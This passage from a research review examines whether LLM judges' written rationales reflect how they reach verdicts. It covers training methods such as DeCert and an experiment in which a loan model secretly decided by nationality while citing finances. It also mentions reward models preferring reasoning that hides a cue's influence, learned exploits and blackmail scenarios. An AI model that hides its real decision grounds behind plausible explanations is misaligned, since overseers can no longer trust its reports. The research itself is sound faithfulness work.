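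The checker, another Qwen model, must also confirm that each claim is true of the two answers. This fixes a weakness in the Qwen team's test, where a false statement did not necessarily lower the score.

### Recall of the human evidence

Chen and colleagues tested whether the judges had learned the reasons people use. They took HelpSteer3 pairs on which the annotators agreed and measured the percentage of the reference evidence that each judge recovered.

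| Judge | Accuracy | Recall of the evidence | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to list differences, untrained | 68.2 | 42.1 | 27.6 |
| After imitating the teacher | 74.5 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
| Then outcome-only training | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.5 |
| Then the full method | 77.7 | 79.6 | 4.6 |

After imitation, training on outcomes alone raised accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered recall by 14.2 points. The full method improved every measure. A third version added the two scores instead of multiplying them, so it gave some credit for good reasons even when the verdict was wrong. Its results fell between those of the other two, with 75.8 per cent accuracy and 71.4 per cent recall.

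Much of the drop in recall could come from shorter lists. In a related experiment, outcome-only training reduced the average number of differences the judge listed from 3.2 to 2.5. If each listed difference were as likely to match as before, the shorter lists alone would reduce recall from 68.3 to about 53 per cent, close to the observed 54.1. The judge may therefore have stopped writing down some of the considerations it used. But its accuracy on RM-Bench, which scores only verdicts, also fell from 73.5 to 71.8 per cent. This suggests that its verdicts had come to rely somewhat more on shortcuts. With the full method, the lists were about as long as before training, so their length does not explain the rise in recall to 79.6 per cent.

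It is less clear whether the reference evidence in this test reflects the annotators' own reasons. Chen and colleagues describe it as the annotators' consensus reasons, but Qwen3.7-Max, another Qwen model, produced it. They do not say how closely it followed the annotators' comments. If Qwen3.7-Max mainly used the verdicts and the answers, the test measures whether a Qwen judge trained by a Qwen teacher gives the reasons another Qwen model would give. Recall of almost 80 per cent, about twice the best result on the Qwen team's test, may reflect similarity between the models as well as the shared format.

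Chen and colleagues also used the 8-billion-parameter judge to choose training pairs for a policy. The policy won 56.4 per cent of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, up from 51.3 before training. Skywork-RM, a scalar reward model that gives no reasons, produced a policy that won 55.1 per cent. On another test, which corrects for length, the difference was 1 point. Chen and colleagues did not train a policy with the outcome-only version of their judge, so they cannot show whether its decline in recall would have affected the policy.

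### Scoring a rationale without a reference

Sun and colleagues object to scoring rationales by their resemblance to a reference, partly because a similar rationale may still make unsupported claims. Their method, DeCert, instead scores them on whether their claims are true, follow from one another, cover the issues that matter, and support the verdict. A judge that correctly noted the risk of bleeding and then chose the answer recommending ibuprofen would score badly on support for the verdict. The total is a geometric mean, so a high score on one criterion can't fully make up for a very low score on another.

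For each training pair, DeCert collected eight judgements from two language models. When all eight had the correct verdict, it picked the best-supported and worst-supported rationales and used DPO to train the judge to prefer the better-supported one.

DeCert also moved the judge's reasons closer to people's. An untrained judge scored 0.206 for overlap with the Qwen team's lists of human reasons. Training raised this to 0.221 without the pairs of correct judgements and to 0.262 with them, although DeCert never used the annotators' comments. The gain is modest, but it is better evidence than a gain measured against references from the model that supervised the training. Judges built on Qwen3-8B were 76.2 per cent accurate on RM-Bench with DeCert and 73.5 per cent accurate with training on verdicts alone.

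The method still depends partly on model-written reasons, because a language model decides which issues matter. It reads the question and both answers and lists up to six issues. It doesn't see the expert's verdict, so it can't tailor the list to justify that verdict. But if the cardiologist noticed a danger missing from the list, a rationale that named it would get no credit for that.

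## Whether a judge's written explanation reveals what it learned

DeCert scores a rationale on whether it supports the verdict, and R-Align scores it on whether it matches a reference. Both would give a high score to a judge that cited answer A's warning about bleeding but chose A for its headings. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a reward model that sees only the generated text can't distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification made up afterwards. Stricter scoring doesn't solve this, because a judge that relied on the warning and one that relied on the headings could write the same explanation.

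Sometimes a judge's explanation visibly doesn't match how it decided, as when the Qwen team rewarded only the reasons and got verdicts that contradicted them. The mismatch is harder to detect when the explanation supports the verdict. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews studies in which written reasoning brought language-model judges closer to human scores, and reports that none tested whether the explanations were faithful, that is, whether they gave the model's actual grounds for its verdict.

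### Loan decisions that followed a known rule

Testing this is easier when the experimenters know what the model learned. Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to judge applications for a $5,000 loan, and described the work in a preliminary write-up posted online, *Do models say what they learn?* Each application gave the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. In the main experiment, the correct verdict was to approve every Canadian and reject every American, regardless of the other details. They prompted the model to assess whether the applicant was likely to repay, write out its reasoning and then recommend approval or rejection.

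The researchers used one training method, GRPO, and varied the rule. A response earned up to 2 points for the correct recommendation and up to half a point each for the right format and a valid answer. It earned nothing for the content of its reasoning, as in outcome-only training of a generative reward model. However, this model judged single applications rather than comparing answers.

The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, learned the rule within about 150 training steps. It then followed the rule on about 99.5 per cent of 2,000 held-out applications but never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 42.8 per cent of responses before training and 43.9 per cent afterwards, usually in a summary of the application.

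In one test, the researchers gave a model two descriptions of the same loan applicant, a 65-year-old administrator whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. Only his nationality differed. When he was Canadian, the model wrote that the deficit was a minor concern and approved the loan. When he was American, it wrote that the deficit could indicate financial strain and that he might soon retire, and it rejected him.

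Each explanation is one that a real loan officer might give. Suppose a bank's officers had decided by nationality but written comments about income and retirement. A method that rewards a model for matching the officers' verdicts and written reasons would then train it to decide by nationality and write about income. The model would score well on both verdicts and reasons, even though the officers' actual reason never appeared in the text.

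Arditi and colleagues also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. The model learned nearly all of them, but it didn't fully learn to approve only applicants whose highest qualification was a high school degree. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response used the relevant attribute to justify the recommendation. For most rules, responses did so fairly rarely, and training changed the rate only modestly. The share of responses that mentioned gender, whether or not they used it as a justification, rose from about 75 to 98 per cent.

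Net income was harder to assess. Under a rule that favoured applicants who spent more than they earned, the model described a surplus of $90 as too small to support a loan, and dismissed a deficit of $940 as insignificant. GPT-4o-mini correctly counted such responses as using net income, but the contradiction is visible only when explanations for different applicants are compared. The measures of rationale quality described earlier score each pair of answers separately, so they could miss a judge that praises brevity in one pair and criticises it in the next.

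Training made the model cite an attribute more often in its explanations if responses citing it before training had tended to reach the correct verdict, and less often if they had tended to reach the wrong one. Nationality never appeared as a reason before training, so GRPO had no examples of it to reinforce.

### Caveats and objections

Arditi and colleagues describe the work as incomplete and below publication standard. They tested one chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality or gender. The prompt asked the model to assess repayment, which may also have steered its explanations towards money. It is often unclear whether a passage uses an attribute or only mentions it, and the researchers think their scoring probably makes the explanations look more faithful than they are. The rules were also simple enough for the model to follow without reasoning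 through them. The researchers expect complex strategies to need such reasoning, and they cite a study of coding tasks in which more capable models usually wrote out the exploits they had learned.

One commenter suggested that a model built for extended reasoning might have behaved differently. Arditi and colleagues thought this possible, but expected that such a model would still not cite nationality or gender. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention the influence of a cue in the prompt more often than ordinary chat models do. But when GPT-4o acted as a reward model and compared the reasoning models' responses, in 63 to 71 per cent of cases it preferred those that did not mention the influence. Training on such preferences could therefore teach a model not to mention it.

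Another commenter found the results unsurprising, arguing that models have no conscious access to what they learn. Nisbett and Wilson had drawn a similar conclusion about people. A reader replied that models can describe some of what they have learned, citing a paper the reader had co-written. The commenter accepted this for simple cases.

### Swapping the applicant but keeping the reasoning

The loan model's reasoning left out the rule, but it could still have affected the recommendation. To test this, the researchers took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in each application, kept the original reasoning, and had the model produce a new recommendation. About 85 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same.

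If the model had taken nationality directly from the application at the last step, nearly all of the recommendations would have changed, so the written reasoning must have influenced most of them. Nationality determined whether the model described the applicant's finances favourably, and that description then determined the recommendation. An explanation can therefore influence a verdict without stating the reason for it.

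Commenters disputed how much this result means. One thought 85 per cent was low, because the reasoning often ends with a phrase such as "likely to repay the loan on time", which nearly states the recommendation. Another argued that nationality had already determined the model's recommendation and that the model was using its own text as a convenient record of it. This commenter expected the reliance on the text to disappear with longer training or more varied tasks.

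In response, Arditi and colleagues let the model add to the old reasoning before it made its recommendation. The share of recommendations that stayed the same fell to 75 per cent. When they also deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model write a new ending, the share fell to about 37 per cent.

In *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), Arditi had the trained model answer without reasoning, and its accuracy fell only slightly. The model evidently followed its reasoning when it was present but usually did not need it. Deleting a rationale tests whether the model needs it, and replacing it tests whether the model follows it, so neither test can substitute for the other.

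### Tests on language-model judges

In the main experiments of *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), models compared answers, and each wrote a detailed explanation before its verdict. When the researchers told these judges to give only the verdict, many became less consistent, on both easy and hard sets of questions. One measure of consistency was whether the answer a judge scored higher when rating each separately also won the direct comparison.

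Writing something before the verdict therefore helped these judges. But the test does not show that the reasons they wrote were the ones that affected their verdicts, or how many verdicts changed. In a different task, detecting claims that a source does not support, *FaithLens* (2025) found that requiring an explanation first had little or no effect on Llama models' predictions.

The type of task may explain the difference. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) examined individual cases and found that reasoning improved verdicts when the judge had to check something, such as the steps of a calculation or a piece of code, but was mostly redundant when surface cues made the better answer apparent. If task type does explain the difference, a rationale is more likely to influence a verdict on code than a verdict on which of two chat replies sounds friendlier.

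Some judges give the verdict before the reason. The output format in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) requires this order, so the written reason comes too late to affect the choice. A judge could still reverse its verdict while explaining it, but Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that judges did so on at most 5.5 per cent of pairs.

Other experiments change a cue and then check whether the explanation mentions it. For *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers labelled two answers with supposed sources and then swapped the labels. The judges preferred answers labelled as an expert's to those labelled as an ordinary human's, and ranked those labelled as a language model's last, a bias the paper calls unacknowledged. An explanation can also mention a cue that did not decide the verdict. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports that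 judges sometimes mentioned an answer's citations but still declared a tie.

The most relevant test for medical experts examined language models that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) took patients a model had rejected and edited their records so that the model's stated reasons no longer applied. Another language model discarded edited records that contradicted themselves. If the stated reasons had caused the rejection, the model should now have accepted the patient.

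The models often kept their original decision. Even when a prompt told the model to list every change that would make the patient eligible, the decision changed in only 57.7 per cent of cases. Flawed edits may account for some of the other cases, since the researchers acknowledge that the checking model can err. A patient may also have been ineligible for a further reason that the model used but did not list. The explanation would then be incomplete rather than invented, but it would still mislead a doctor who relied on it about what had to change.

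### Interpreting the edits

A similar pair of tests would work for a reward model trained on experts' reasons, though no one seems to have published them. In the warfarin example, suppose the judge chooses A and writes that A warns of bleeding. Researchers could replace this rationale with one that favours B, leave both answers unchanged, and have the judge give a new verdict. Separately, they could remove the warning from A and have the judge write a new rationale and verdict. The table shows the most likely interpretation of each combination of results.

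| Rationale replaced, answers unchanged | Warning removed, new rationale | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | Verdict changes | The warning affects the verdict, at least partly through the written reasoning |
| Verdict changes | Verdict stays | The rationale influences the verdict, but something else determines which way it argues |
| Verdict stays | Verdict changes | The judge uses the warning but doesn't depend on writing about it |
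| Verdict stays | Verdict stays | The judge learned to write the expert's words but decides on other grounds |

The loan model belongs in the second row because its recommendations usually followed the old reasoning but depended on nationality, not on the finances it described. If replacing the rationale doesn't change the verdict, a close match between the rationale and the expert's comments shows only that the judge learned the words. We would need further evidence, such as a response to the missing warning, to show that the judge uses the reason itself.

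The replacement has to be realistic. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that, in scenarios where models might resort to blackmail or whistleblowing, hand-written changes to their reasoning had almost no effect. Models often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit. Replacements sampled from the model itself had much larger effects, and for some types of sentence they eliminated the behaviour. For a judge, it would be better to sample many rationales for the same pair and use one that favours B. Researchers should also remove any closing sentence that announces the winner, or a changed verdict might show only that the judge can copy a conclusion.

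A verdict that changes when the reasoning is altered can be misleading too. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that altering a model's reasoning mostly measured how much the model depended on having text in the expected format, whatever it said. Comparing the altered reasoning with meaningless filler can separate the effect of format from the effect of content. The researchers also rewarded a model for depending on its reasoning, but this did not measurably improve faithfulness. The model could earn the reward by relying on the presence of a reasoning passage rather than its content.

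### A rationale as a claim to check

A rationale that doesn't determine the verdict can still be useful, because a person can check its claims. If a judge writes that A warns of bleeding and B doesn't, a pharmacist can confirm both statements and decide whether they justify choosing A, without knowing what happened inside the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for language models' explanations of themselves, and its title suggests judging explanations by whether people can act on them.

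A judge's explanation usually makes its verdict clear but rarely reveals when that verdict is wrong. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people read judges' rationales without seeing the question or the answers. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they could identify that verdict from 87 per cent of the rationales, while only 2 per cent pointed to the correct answer.

Explanations can also help people decide. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who saw a model's answer and explanation were 72.5 per cent accurate, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only the answer and 60 per cent for the model alone. The gain over the model suggests that participants who saw explanations did more than defer to it. Still, when the model was wrong, they recovered from its error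 less than half the time.

The benefit depends on a reader who can check the claim, and another language model may do this poorly. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three language-model judges assessed explanations of why a system had denied someone's request. They rated the reasons correct (4 or 5 out of 5) in 84 to 89 per cent of cases, but their ratings were barely better than chance at identifying which explanations were faithful to the decision.

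Readers also check explanations one at a time, whereas a policy learns from thousands of verdicts whose explanations nobody reads. A reader could verify every sum in the loan model's explanations and never discover its rule. Arditi and colleagues point out that counting approvals by nationality would quickly reveal the rule, but someone would have to suspect nationality first.
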